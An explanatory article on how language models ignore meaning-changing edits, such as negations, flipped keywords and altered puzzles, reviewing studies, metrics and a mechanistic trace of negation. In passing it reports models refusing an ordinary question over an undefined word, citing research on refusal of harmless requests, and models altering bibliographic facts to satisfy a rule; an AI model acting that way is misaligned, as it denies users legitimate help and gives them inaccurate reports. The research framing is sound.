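# Language models that ignore changes in meaning: security, bias and auditing risks

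## What it means for a model to ignore a change of meaning

Undersensitivity occurs when a change to a language model's input calls for a different output, but the model gives the old output anyway. The change can be a single word, such as a "not" inserted into a question, a "maximum" turned into a "minimum", or a different age in a patient's record. The opposite failure, oversensitivity, occurs when a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typo or a synonym, alters the output.

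One pair of questions from the website Quora can lead a model to make both errors, changing its answer when the meaning stays the same and keeping its answer when the meaning changes. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether two questions ask the same thing. The model correctly labelled "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. When "digitized" replaced "digital" in one question, the two still asked the same thing, but the model changed its label to non-duplicate, with 92.3% confidence. When "sameness" replaced "difference" instead, the edited question asked for the opposite of the other, but the model still labelled them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

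A *minimal pair* consists of an input and a version of it with one controlled edit. The edit is *meaning-preserving* if the correct output stays the same, as when "digitized" replaces "digital", and *meaning-altering* if the correct output changes, as when "sameness" replaces "difference".

Newer, larger models make the same errors as BERT. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions with and without a negation. When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. One such answer was "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *perturber* (2026), which describes a software library for making meaning-preserving edits, shows a few cases of oversensitivity, in which a doubled space or a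 typo flipped a model's answer. These examples don't establish how often this happens.

### The two errors in symbols

Chen and colleagues define both errors for a model *f*, whose output on an input *x* is *f(x)*, and a *reference judgment* *O*. The reference judgment *O(x)* is the correct output for *x*, which people, a rule or a test program settle; papers call its source the oracle. Take an input that the model gets right, so that *f(x) = O(x)*, and let *x′* be an edited version of it. On this pair the model is

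- undersensitive if *f(x′) = f(x)* while *O(x′) ≠ O(x)*;
- oversensitive if *f(x′) ≠ f(x)* while *O(x′) = O(x)*.

In both cases, the model gets the edited input wrong. For undersensitivity, this follows from *f(x′) = f(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x′)*. The model's output is correct for *x* and stays the same for *x′*, but the correct output changes. This reasoning requires the model to be right about *x*. If it were wrong about *x*, its unchanged output might happen to be correct for *x′*, which should not count as an error.

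The *repeat rate* also counts only minimal pairs whose original the model answers correctly. Of those pairs, it takes the ones where the edit changes the meaning and measures the share on which the model gives the same output for both versions. Yoon and colleagues found repeat rates of 37–71%.

For a model that is right about the original, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Correct output stays the same | Correct output changes |
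|---|---|---|
| **Model's output stays the same** | Correct | Undersensitivity |
| **Model's output changes** | Oversensitivity | Correct only if the new output is the right one |

### A model that always gives the same answer

Suppose a model answers "duplicate" for every pair of questions. Typos and synonyms never change its output, so *f(x′) ≠ f(x)* never holds and the model has no oversensitivity. For the same reason, its repeat rate is 100%, the worst possible value. An evaluator who tested only meaning-preserving edits would give this useless model a perfect robustness score.

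The constant model would also pass every *swap test*, because it gives the same output for every input. A swap test is a bias test that changes only a marker of group membership, such as a name, and checks that the output stays the same.

A test that checks only whether a model's output stays the same after an edit cannot establish that the model is reliable. The output would stay the same if the model interpreted the edit correctly and treated it as irrelevant, but also if the edited words had no influence on the model. Distinguishing these cases requires edits that should change the output. If evaluators count only whether the output changed after those edits, however, a model that changes its output at every edit would look flawless. *Pair accuracy*, the share of minimal pairs on which a model answers both members correctly, detects both failures if the test includes edits that should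 change the output and edits that should not.

### When a new answer is still wrong

A model's output can change when the meaning of its input changes and still be wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-4, now an old model. Asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the familiar Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. Asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. This is not undersensitivity, because the output changed, but the user is no better off than if it had not. In a letter-counting example, however, GPT-4 gave the same answer, 30, for a string of 30 letters and a string of 29.

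Some experiments cannot distinguish a correct response to a change of meaning from an incorrect one. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) reversed a key word in programming problems, for example "max" to "min", and ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem. A program that still passed had solved the old problem. About 54% failed, and the paper counts these as reactions to the edit. But a program could fail because it correctly solved the new problem or because it solved neither, so the models handled the edit correctly at most about 54% of the time.

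A model that answers wrongly after a change of meaning may be repeating its original answer or may be confused by the edit. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) examined cases where reading-comprehension models of its time answered correctly on the original passage and on a control version, but wrongly after an edit that changed the meaning. In 82% of these cases, the model repeated its original answer. If the edits had merely confused the models, we would expect their wrong answers to vary more.

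### The correct output depends on the task

Whether an edit is meaning-altering in the sense used here depends on the task and the rest of the input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", and the conclusion is "we should have some outdoor activities". Replacing "great" with its antonym "bad" makes the premise sound odd, but the conclusion still follows from the second half of the sentence. The correct label is therefore unchanged, and a model that keeps it is right. If the task were to say whether the speaker likes the weather, the same edit would reverse the correct output.

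Conversely, replacing a word with a synonym can change a sentence's meaning. "The whole race of human kind" does not mean "the whole competition of human kind", although a thesaurus may list "race" and "competition" as synonyms. Experimenters who generate edits automatically from lists of synonyms and antonyms therefore have to check that the reference judgment changed or stayed the same as they assumed.

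The size of an edit also doesn't show whether it changes the meaning. Doubling a space can leave the meaning intact, while adding the three-letter word "not" can reverse it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this point in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A distance measure that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard to build as a model that solves the task perfectly, because anyone with the measure could label a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Sorting edits into harmless and important ones therefore requires knowing the right answers.

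Sometimes the correct new output is a refusal or an admission that no answer exists. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, imagine an assistant that hears "I want some coffee" and offers to bring some. If the user says "I don't want some coffee", there may be nothing for the assistant to do, but it should still change its reply. Even "Sorry, I cannot help with that" would show that the negation had an effect. Open questions can also have many correct answers when negated, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon and colleagues therefore checked whether the answer had changed in meaning, and then whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city.

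### Where the idea comes from

Research on fooling neural networks began with oversensitivity in image recognition, where a little invisible noise could change a network's label for a picture. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, argued that language systems suffered instead from overstability, a failure to respond to changes in meaning. To test systems that answer questions about a paragraph, they changed a question's meaning by swapping names, numbers and adjectives, combined it with a false answer to form a statement, and added that statement to the paragraph. For example, they might add "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" to a paragraph about Nikola Tesla's move to Prague in 1880. A system that then says Tesla moved to Chicago has treated a sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were about Tesla. Across sixteen systems,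 the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

This does not quite match the later definition. The added sentence did not change the correct answer, so a system that switched to "Chicago" changed its output when it should not have, which is oversensitivity under Chen and colleagues' formula. The overstability is in the system's underlying failure to distinguish two similar sentences.

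Niu and Bansal brought the idea closer to its present form. They divided edits to a conversation into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change" strategies and tested dialogue systems on both. One system had learned from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Its replies scored 5.94 for agreement with the original human reply on technical verbs such as "install". When they negated the main verb of the user's messages, the score should have fallen if the system had registered the change, but it was 6.06. Scores this low make the measure imprecise, but it shows no sign that the system reacted to the negation.

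Niu and Bansal's other test case, DynoNet, came close to the constant model. DynoNet exchanges messages with a partner to find an item both have on their lists, and it did not change its behavior in response to negation or antonyms. Niu and Bansal traced this to its using only the names of entities in the messages. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) similarly found, by deleting words from questions about pictures, that the network relied largely on the picture and ignored many of the question's words.

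Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed an extreme case of this failure in image recognition. They built a network that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. The network uses only some of those values to classify the image. They combined these values from one picture with the remaining values from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 categories. They blamed the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence for the right label but not for using the rest. A network of ordinary design showed the same failure.

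*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "undersensitivity" for a model's failure to respond to a change of meaning. In one example, a BERT model was given a passage about a French fort and the question "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" It answered "San Mateo", with 98% probability. Welbl and colleagues then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", and the model gave the same answer with 99% probability. The passage does not mention Oppenheimer, and the model could have declined to answer, because its training had included unanswerable questions.

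Welbl and colleagues searched for such edits automatically and counted a success only when the old answer became more probable. Swapping ordinary words succeeded on up to 95% of the questions tested, but when they checked a sample of these successes, only 51% were sound questions with a different correct answer. Another 15% still had the same answer, and most of the rest were incoherent or ungrammatical. Swapping names succeeded on fewer questions, though still on more than half, and 84% of the successes in their sample were valid.

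Different research groups have also called undersensitivity "overstability", "excessive invariance" and "obstinacy", and oversensitivity "fickleness". Chen and colleagues chose "obstinate" and "fickle" to avoid the confusion that the older names caused. They reported that training a model against oversensitivity can worsen its undersensitivity. More recently, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used "oversensitivity" in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* for an unrelated problem, models that refuse harmless requests.

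### Why the failure bears on safety

Many software failures produce an error message, a garbled reply or a blank screen, but an undersensitive model returns a fluent answer in the expected format that is correct for a very similar case. Two people can notice oversensitivity if they phrase the same question differently and compare answers. With undersensitivity, the answers they compare match, which most people would find reassuring. A user also normally submits only one version of a question, so there is nothing to compare.

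Confidence scores do little to reveal when a model has ignored a change of meaning. In the Quora example, the model's confidence rose after the meaning-altering edit. The rise from 98% to 99% in the Fort Caroline case is weaker evidence, because Welbl and colleagues were searching for edits that raised confidence. But Yoon and colleagues found that, on average across six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation.

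A model's *rationale*, the explanation or written reasoning it gives with its answer, may not reveal the error. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models on questions about which drugs are safe for a patient, changing a fact such as age or kidney function so that a safety rule started or stopped applying. The rationales often acknowledged the changed fact, but the final answers kept the old judgment. Ismailov and Asanova saw something similar in their programming problems, where the wording of the rationales changed but the programs still solved the original task. Their test included *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some of their edits only replaced a common word with jargon, so it is debatable whether the program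 should have changed. The medical cases are less debatable because experts had checked each question against a published prescribing rule. A doctor who skimmed such a rationale would see the patient's new details, followed by advice for the patient as originally described.

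## Familiar problems whose changed conditions are ignored

Models often miss an edit that changes a problem's meaning when the edited problem closely resembles a well-known one. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a school exercise to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024. A boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water takes 8 hours to travel downstream from A to B in a 3 km/h current, and the exercise is to find how long the return trip takes. The boat moves downstream at 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, so the distance is 18 × 8 = 144 km. It returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the trip back takes 12 hours, as o1 correctly answered.

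The researchers then replaced "traveling" with "drifting". A drifting boat moves only as fast as the current, so the distance becomes 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return trip takes 2 hours. o1 repeated its calculation for the original problem and answered 12 hours.

### How a stored solution can take over

A language model learns to predict the next word in its training text, and it writes its answers in the same way, one piece at a time. The training text contains classic exercises many times over, usually followed by the same solution. The error on the boat problem could then arise in four steps:

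1. The edited question shares nearly all its words with the original, so the most probable continuation is the start of the usual solution.
2. The model writes the first line of that solution, which adds the boat's speed to the current's. This is where "drifting" should have made a difference.
3. Each later line builds on the earlier ones. If the boat really had moved at 18 km/h, then 144 km and 12 hours would be correct.
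4. The model finishes with a consistent calculation, and nothing in it signals that the first line was wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but Yan and colleagues did not measure it directly because they observed only o1's output. It fits well with one of their observations, in which o1 missed the change when the question used either "drifting" or "floating" alone but caught it when the question used both, so a stronger cue was enough to displace the usual solution.

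In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that memory contributes to these errors. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

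To measure memorization, the researchers gave nine models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The more closely a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). If the altered riddles were merely difficult or badly worded, memorizing the originals should not have made models worse at them.

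### One-word changes to programming problems

LeetCode is a website of programming exercises for job interview practice, and many solutions to them are online. Ismailov and Asanova took 50 of its problems and edited the descriptions in three ways. *Deletion* removed a tenth of the words at a time. A *flip* swapped one key word, such as "max" for "min". A *jargon* edit replaced an ordinary noun with an obscure technical one. They applied each kind of edit to a problem up to ten times, keeping the earlier changes, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write the flips and jargon edits.

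A LeetCode problem also supplies the name of the function to write, which often describes the task. Ismailov and Asanova gave models the edited problems once with this name and once with the neutral name "solved" in its place. They tested three ordinary models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three reasoning models (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro). To save money, they tested the reasoning models only on flips and jargon edits with the name hidden. They ran all 11,853 resulting programs on the tests for the original problems.

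| Edit | Passed original tests, name shown | Passed original tests, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | about 85% | 65% |
| Flip | 46% | 34% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |

The 54% failure rate after flips, mentioned earlier, covers only the three ordinary models with the name shown.

In the deletion tests, the models could usually reconstruct a familiar problem from fragments of text and a function name. It is unclear how much text was left, because the paper reports a 90% loss but also describes removing 10% of the *remaining* words at each step, which would leave about 35% after ten steps. The ability to fill in missing text helps when a user writes a sloppy description, but it also lets a model write a complete program without relying on the word that someone changed.

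Hiding the function name cut pass rates by 10 to 21 percentage points, and Ismailov and Asanova conclude that the name anchors the model to the old solution. However, they left the original name in place when they flipped the description, so a function with a name like "maxProfit" could have a description asking for the minimum. A model that followed the name would be resolving a contradiction in its instructions, perhaps badly, and might well have detected the edit. The results with the name hidden are therefore a cleaner test of undersensitivity, and in those results a third of the programs still passed the old tests after a flip.

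### From "characters" to "phonemes"

The paper's main worked example is LeetCode problem 434, where the task is to count the segments in a string of text. A segment is an unbroken sequence of non-space characters, so "the cat sat" has three. The usual program splits the text at its spaces and counts the pieces. Successive jargon edits changed "characters" to "scalars", "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" (the distinct sounds of a language) and "morphemes" (its smallest units of meaning). All six models kept splitting at spaces, and every program passed the original tests. One reasoning model turned the new word back into the old one by restating the definition as a sequence of "non-space characters (morphemes)".

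Ismailov and Asanova treat this as a full return to the original task, but the old program is arguably still right. Scalars, glyphs and graphemes are all units of written text, and switching between them doesn't move the spaces. Even with phonemes, "the cat sat" has three segments. The answers differ only in odd cases. In "cat - dog", the dash is a segment of characters but has no sound, so a strict reader would count two segments of phonemes instead of three. A careful programmer would probably ask what the question meant, but the models couldn't, because the researchers required them to return code. The example shows that models translate strange terms into familiar ones, but it is weak evidence of undersensitivity because it isn't clear that the reference judgment changed.

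### What the 54% figure can support

A program that fails the original tests has not necessarily solved the new problem, and several features of the study make other causes of failure likely. The models failed 8–15% of the unedited problems, and they would presumably have failed many of these after a flip as well. The flips also accumulated, and by the tenth, pass rates had fallen below 30% for most of the ordinary models, so the 54% average combines lightly and heavily edited problems. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to make each change subtle and non-obvious, but they did not write new solutions to confirm that the resulting problems made sense, and a program written for an incoherent problem would also fail the old tests.

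Passes are also ambiguous, though less so. According to the paper's limitations section, some edited problems may have been compatible with the original tests, so a program that passed could be correct. But a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by accident, so a pass is good evidence that the model solved the original problem. If the models could solve 85–92% of the unedited problems and 46% of their programs still passed after flips, they repeated the old solution for roughly 50–54% of the problems they could solve, assuming that every flip changed the correct program. The study therefore supports the claim that models often return the old solution.

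The paper's summary also states that reasoning models are less sensitive to flips than ordinary models. However, their pass rate after flips was only 1.6 points higher, which was not statistically significant. After jargon edits it was 4.0 points higher, which was significant, but keeping the old program is often defensible after those edits. Reasoning models may also be better programmers. If they solve more of the original problems, they have more correct solutions to repeat, so their pass rate could be higher even if they were equally sensitive to edits.

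### Puzzles that need a different method

Yan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having people write and check the edits. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly brain teasers and reasoning exercises for children, and altered each one so that it needed a completely different solution. They could not change only the numbers, because models already handle that well. Moderators then checked that each altered puzzle had one reasonable answer. This produced 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

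In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. After a response from GPT-4.5 identified the English phrase "opposite directions" as ambiguous, the researchers specified that the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west, but o1 still answered incorrectly.

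The researchers gave each text problem to 23 models five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Scores on the altered problems were on average 52 percentage points lower than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, and o1 fell from 86% to 30%. Even when the researchers gave credit if any of the five attempts was right, o1 solved only 43% of the altered problems, against 94% of the originals, so bad luck does not explain the drop. On the image problems, the average drop was 35 points.

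Models did worst when the edit left the problem with no solution. The set included 32 such text problems, such as which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. No model recognized more than 15% of them as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognized 3%. GPT-4o, the grader, had a similar weakness. Yan and colleagues had to instruct it not to question the reference answers, because otherwise it found fault with the altered problem even when given the correct answer.

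The grader recorded only whether each answer was right, so the scores don't show how often a wrong answer matched the old one. Some of the drop could come from altered problems that were harder. The annotators had also chosen originals that leading models could already solve, which raised the starting scores. But difficulty alone can't easily explain a drop of 52 points, because most of the puzzles are elementary and several become easier after the edit, such as the one in which the cars never meet.

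### Three ways to lose a condition

A model's written reasoning can show where it abandons the new condition. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a test named ReasoningTrap from 84 altered competition mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. When they read the models' reasoning, they found three recurring patterns:

- In *interpretation overload*, the model keeps proposing new readings of a plain statement until one fits the familiar problem. A classic puzzle about breeding rabbits leads to the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the two before it. The altered version says the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided the rabbits were *temporarily* infertile and produced the Fibonacci numbers anyway.
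- In *input distrust*, the model decides that the condition is a typo or a mistranslation. One puzzle stated outright that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs. A model took the statement for an error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- In *partial attention to instructions*, the model follows some of the conditions, usually the last or most prominent ones, and drops the rest.

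Jang and colleagues also measured how far a model's reasoning drifted toward the old solution. They split the reasoning into *p* paragraphs, converted each into a vector of numbers *rᵢ* that represents its content, and compared it with vectors for the written solutions to the original and altered problems. Their *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs that lie closer to the original solution:

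*S* = (1/*p*) × the number of paragraphs *i* for which cos(*rᵢ*, *r*_orig) > cos(*rᵢ*, *r*_mod)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Accuracy barely changed while the ratio was below about 40%, but fell sharply above that. When reasoning models answered incorrectly, the ratio tended to rise as they reasoned. This fits the boat example, where every line after the first extended the old solution. The ratio is a rough measure because two solutions can use similar vocabulary but differ in logic.

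### Could the model be correcting a typo?

People often make mistakes when typing questions, and a helpful model should infer what they meant. Someone who asks when two cars driving apart will meet may have miswritten a standard exercise. On this view, a model that solves the standard exercise has detected the change and reasonably treated it as a mistake.

Yan and colleagues tested the objection that models mistake the changes for typos and correct them. Before each problem, they added a guarantee that it was correct and an instruction to follow its literal wording. The average gap between scores on the original and altered problems shrank only from 52.0 to 46.9 points. o1 improved more than most, from 30% to 41% on the altered problems, but this was still far below its 86% on the originals. Typo correction therefore probably did not cause most of the errors.

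A model that assumes a typo after the user has ruled out typos disregards both the changed wording and the user's guarantee. Input distrust could explain this, since the guarantee only works if the model believes it, and some models don't. But silently correcting the question doesn't help the user. A model that suspects a mistake can say so or answer both versions, and o1 did neither in its answer about the drifting boat.

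The guarantee also made some models so literal that they rejected ordinary questions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems fell from 82% to 44%. When asked whether a coin game was fair, Gemini replied that it could not answer because the problem had not defined "fair".

Worked examples helped somewhat. Across nine leading models, showing the original problem and its solution before the altered one raised scores on altered problems by 5 points on average, or by 13 points when combined with the guarantee. Showing five other altered problems with their solutions raised scores by 10 points. The best result with any of these methods was o1's 49%. For the problems with no solution, the guarantee and one solved example together raised scores by 27 points on average. GPT-4.5 reached 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%. These methods also depend on the user suspecting beforehand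 that the model will miss a change, and a user who knew which word it would miss could just emphasize that word.

### Does longer reasoning help?

We might expect a model that writes out its reasoning to catch a changed condition, because it has more opportunities to reread the question. The fairest test compares the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. For models that offer both modes, the table gives accuracy on Yan and colleagues' altered text problems and Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles.

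| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 25% |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21% | 24% |
| Jang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Jang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |

Reasoning made little difference in three of the six comparisons and substantially worsened performance in the other three. Overlooking the altered condition does not explain why Alibaba's Qwen3 models did worse. Jang and colleagues used another model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected that condition. With reasoning on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's puzzle responses passed this check, but only 38% of those reached the right answer.

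Reasoning models also did worse on most of Jang and colleagues' altered mathematics problems, but these results deserve less weight because some of the reference answers are wrong, including three of the six for the sample mathematics problems in the paper. One problem asks for every *x* satisfying (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2. The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another asks for the least value of *a* + *b* when *b* can be any number greater than 1. The key gives a value, but no least value exists because *b* can always be closer to 1. A third answer gives 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. Errors like these cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so they may most affect the scores of models that are best at mathematics.

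The effect of reasoning length is also unclear. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 51%. Its accuracy on the original AIME problems fell from 73% to 29%, so the cutoff is not a general fix. By contrast, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on a second set of altered mathematics problems from 27% to 39%. Longer reasoning can evidently help a model work out a new solution, but it can also lead the model back to the solution of the original problem.

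Reasoning models have particular trouble with edits that remove necessary information. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems, so that the correct response was to point out the gap. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, pointed it out in 47% of the problems, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 17%. Another reasoning model, o1, did so in 56%, so reasoning training does not always cause the problem. Reasoning models often wrote early in their responses that something was missing, but then returned to the question and guessed at what the user had intended. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

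Reasoning can make models obey an explicit instruction more often, but it can also make their answers less accurate. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for lists of academic literature containing only peer-reviewed journal articles. Models without reasoning broke this rule in 66–75% of cases, and reasoning models in 13–26%. But reasoning models also altered facts to satisfy the rule, for example by assigning a conference paper to a journal that never published it. The task was not an altered version of a famous problem, so the models had no single memorized answer that could lead them to ignore the instruction.

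### Newer models

The experiments with altered programs, puzzles and mathematics problems all used models from 2025 or earlier. Fascendini and colleagues' riddle test covers newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the nine models tested answered every original and altered riddle ten times. On average, the models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 91% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there.

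People showed the opposite pattern. A hundred adults at Princeton University solved 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered versions, which shows that the altered riddles were not especially confusing. The comparison with models is not entirely fair, though, because the researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle and so had an old answer to repeat.

It isn't clear whether the effect has shrunk. The 34-point gap on riddles is smaller than the 52-point gap that Yan and colleagues found, but the problems, languages and models all differ. On the riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, had one of the largest, which suggests that a developer can greatly reduce the problem. But Claude Opus 4.6, also a 2026 model, had one of the largest drops. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without its reasoning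 mode, so their results don't show how the models perform when they reason at length. No one appears to have published a repeat of the three 2025 experiments on 2026 models.

Some of the newest models still reproduce large amounts of existing code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build whole software projects from specifications. The real projects' code was public and may have been in the training data. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had 24–30 tasks, out of 186, where more than half of the generated code matched the real project in runs of 12 tokens. Eight other models didn't exceed half on any task. The specifications described the real projects faithfully, so the test doesn't show what these models would do if a requirement changed.

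## How models process negation and why they repeat the original answer

Negation is one of the few meaning-altering edits that researchers have traced inside a model. Adding "not" changes the correct answer but leaves the rest of the question unchanged, so any difference in the model's internal values must come from that word. Two research groups published detailed studies of this in 2026. Both found that models register the "not", but the groups disagree about why models so often give the original answer anyway.

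### How often the answer stays the same

Yoon and colleagues built their test from six existing sets of questions. Two ask about facts, such as a country's capital, two require reasoning about people and places with invented names, and two ask about pictures. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and discarded versions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or not a plain negation of the original. This left 105,048 pairs, about half of which they kept for the final test.

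| Model | Correct on original question | Repeat rate under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was of the right kind 87–98% of the time, such as one city replaced by another. The researchers did not check whether the new answers were true, so the models may have answered fewer negated questions correctly than these figures suggest.

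GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the models tested, but it also screened the questions and graded the answers, which could have biased the results. This probably doesn't explain the high repeat rates, because on a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, its labels for whether an answer was a repeat matched the human majority in 98% of cases.

Memorized facts don't fully explain the repeated answers either. In SynthWorlds, one of the reasoning collections, the names are invented and the model has to work from documents supplied with the question. Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated its original answer in 65% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 68%. Models can evidently repeat an answer they have just worked out as readily as one they learned in training.

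Tests of older models found the same weakness. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-3 and its contemporaries were often insensitive to negation, and that larger models were no better unless they had been trained to follow instructions. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) tested models on about 400,000 sentences and found that further training on negation helped but did not solve the problem. Larger models now seem to do better, at least within the Gemma 3 family, where the repeat rate falls from 61% to 37% as model size increases.

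### Two conditions that make repetition more likely

The models' tendency to repeat confident answers is surprising, because someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that isn't. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its original answer. Confidence and repetition were more strongly related in some models than in others, and repetition did not always rise steadily with confidence.

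Repetition also depended on which answer the model had to avoid. Under negation, models gave certain answers repeatedly, which the researchers call *negation bias*. When the original answer was the one the model favored, Gemma 3 12B changed it in only 34% of cases, compared with 53% otherwise. The difference went in the same direction in 42 of 44 combinations of model and question collection. Part of this difference may be circular, because the researchers identified the favored answers from the same outputs that they scored, so an answer could count as favored because the model had repeated it.

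### Tracing a word through a model

A language model splits its input into tokens and stores a vector for each one, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *neurons* transform the information at a single token. The model forms its answer at the last token of the prompt, so the effect of "not" has to reach that position.

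*Activation patching* shows which route the model takes. The researchers run the model on the original question and the negated one, saving the internal values from both runs. They then rerun one question, replacing a small part of its internal values with the corresponding part from the other run. If the model's preference moves toward the other question's answer, that part carried relevant information.

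To measure the movement, let *a* be the original answer, "Madrid", and *b* the answer that the model gives under negation, "Paris". For a prompt *x*, the preference for Paris is the gap

*g(x)* = log *P(b | x)* − log *P(a | x)*.

If *x* is the original question, *x*_neg the negated one and *g*_patched the gap after patching, then the effect of the patch is

(*g(x*_neg*)* − *g*_patched) / (*g(x*_neg*)* − *g(x)*).

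Suppose the gap is +4 for the negated question and −6 for the original, and a patch lowers the +4 to +2. The patch has undone 2 of the 10 points that separate the two questions, or 20% of the effect of "not". A value of 100% would mean that the model preferred Madrid as strongly as it does for the original question.

### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues first traced cases in which negation worked. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", their account of Gemma 3 12B runs as follows, with figures that are averages over many questions:

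1. In the early layers, "not" alters the vectors for the words that state what kind of answer the question wants, "the capital of". Patching this route undoes 15% of the effect of negation.
2. In the middle layers, the altered information moves from those words and others to the last token. The direct route from "not" to the last token hardly matters, at 1.3%.
3. Attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" weaken. One of them gives 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in an ordinary question, but only 9% in a negated one.
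4. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and so keep city names in play. In a question about an object's color, one such head favored "color", "colour" and "pigment" without picking a particular color.
5. Neurons then raise particular candidates above the rest, here "Paris". They tend to raise the same candidates within a category, whichever answer the question rules out.

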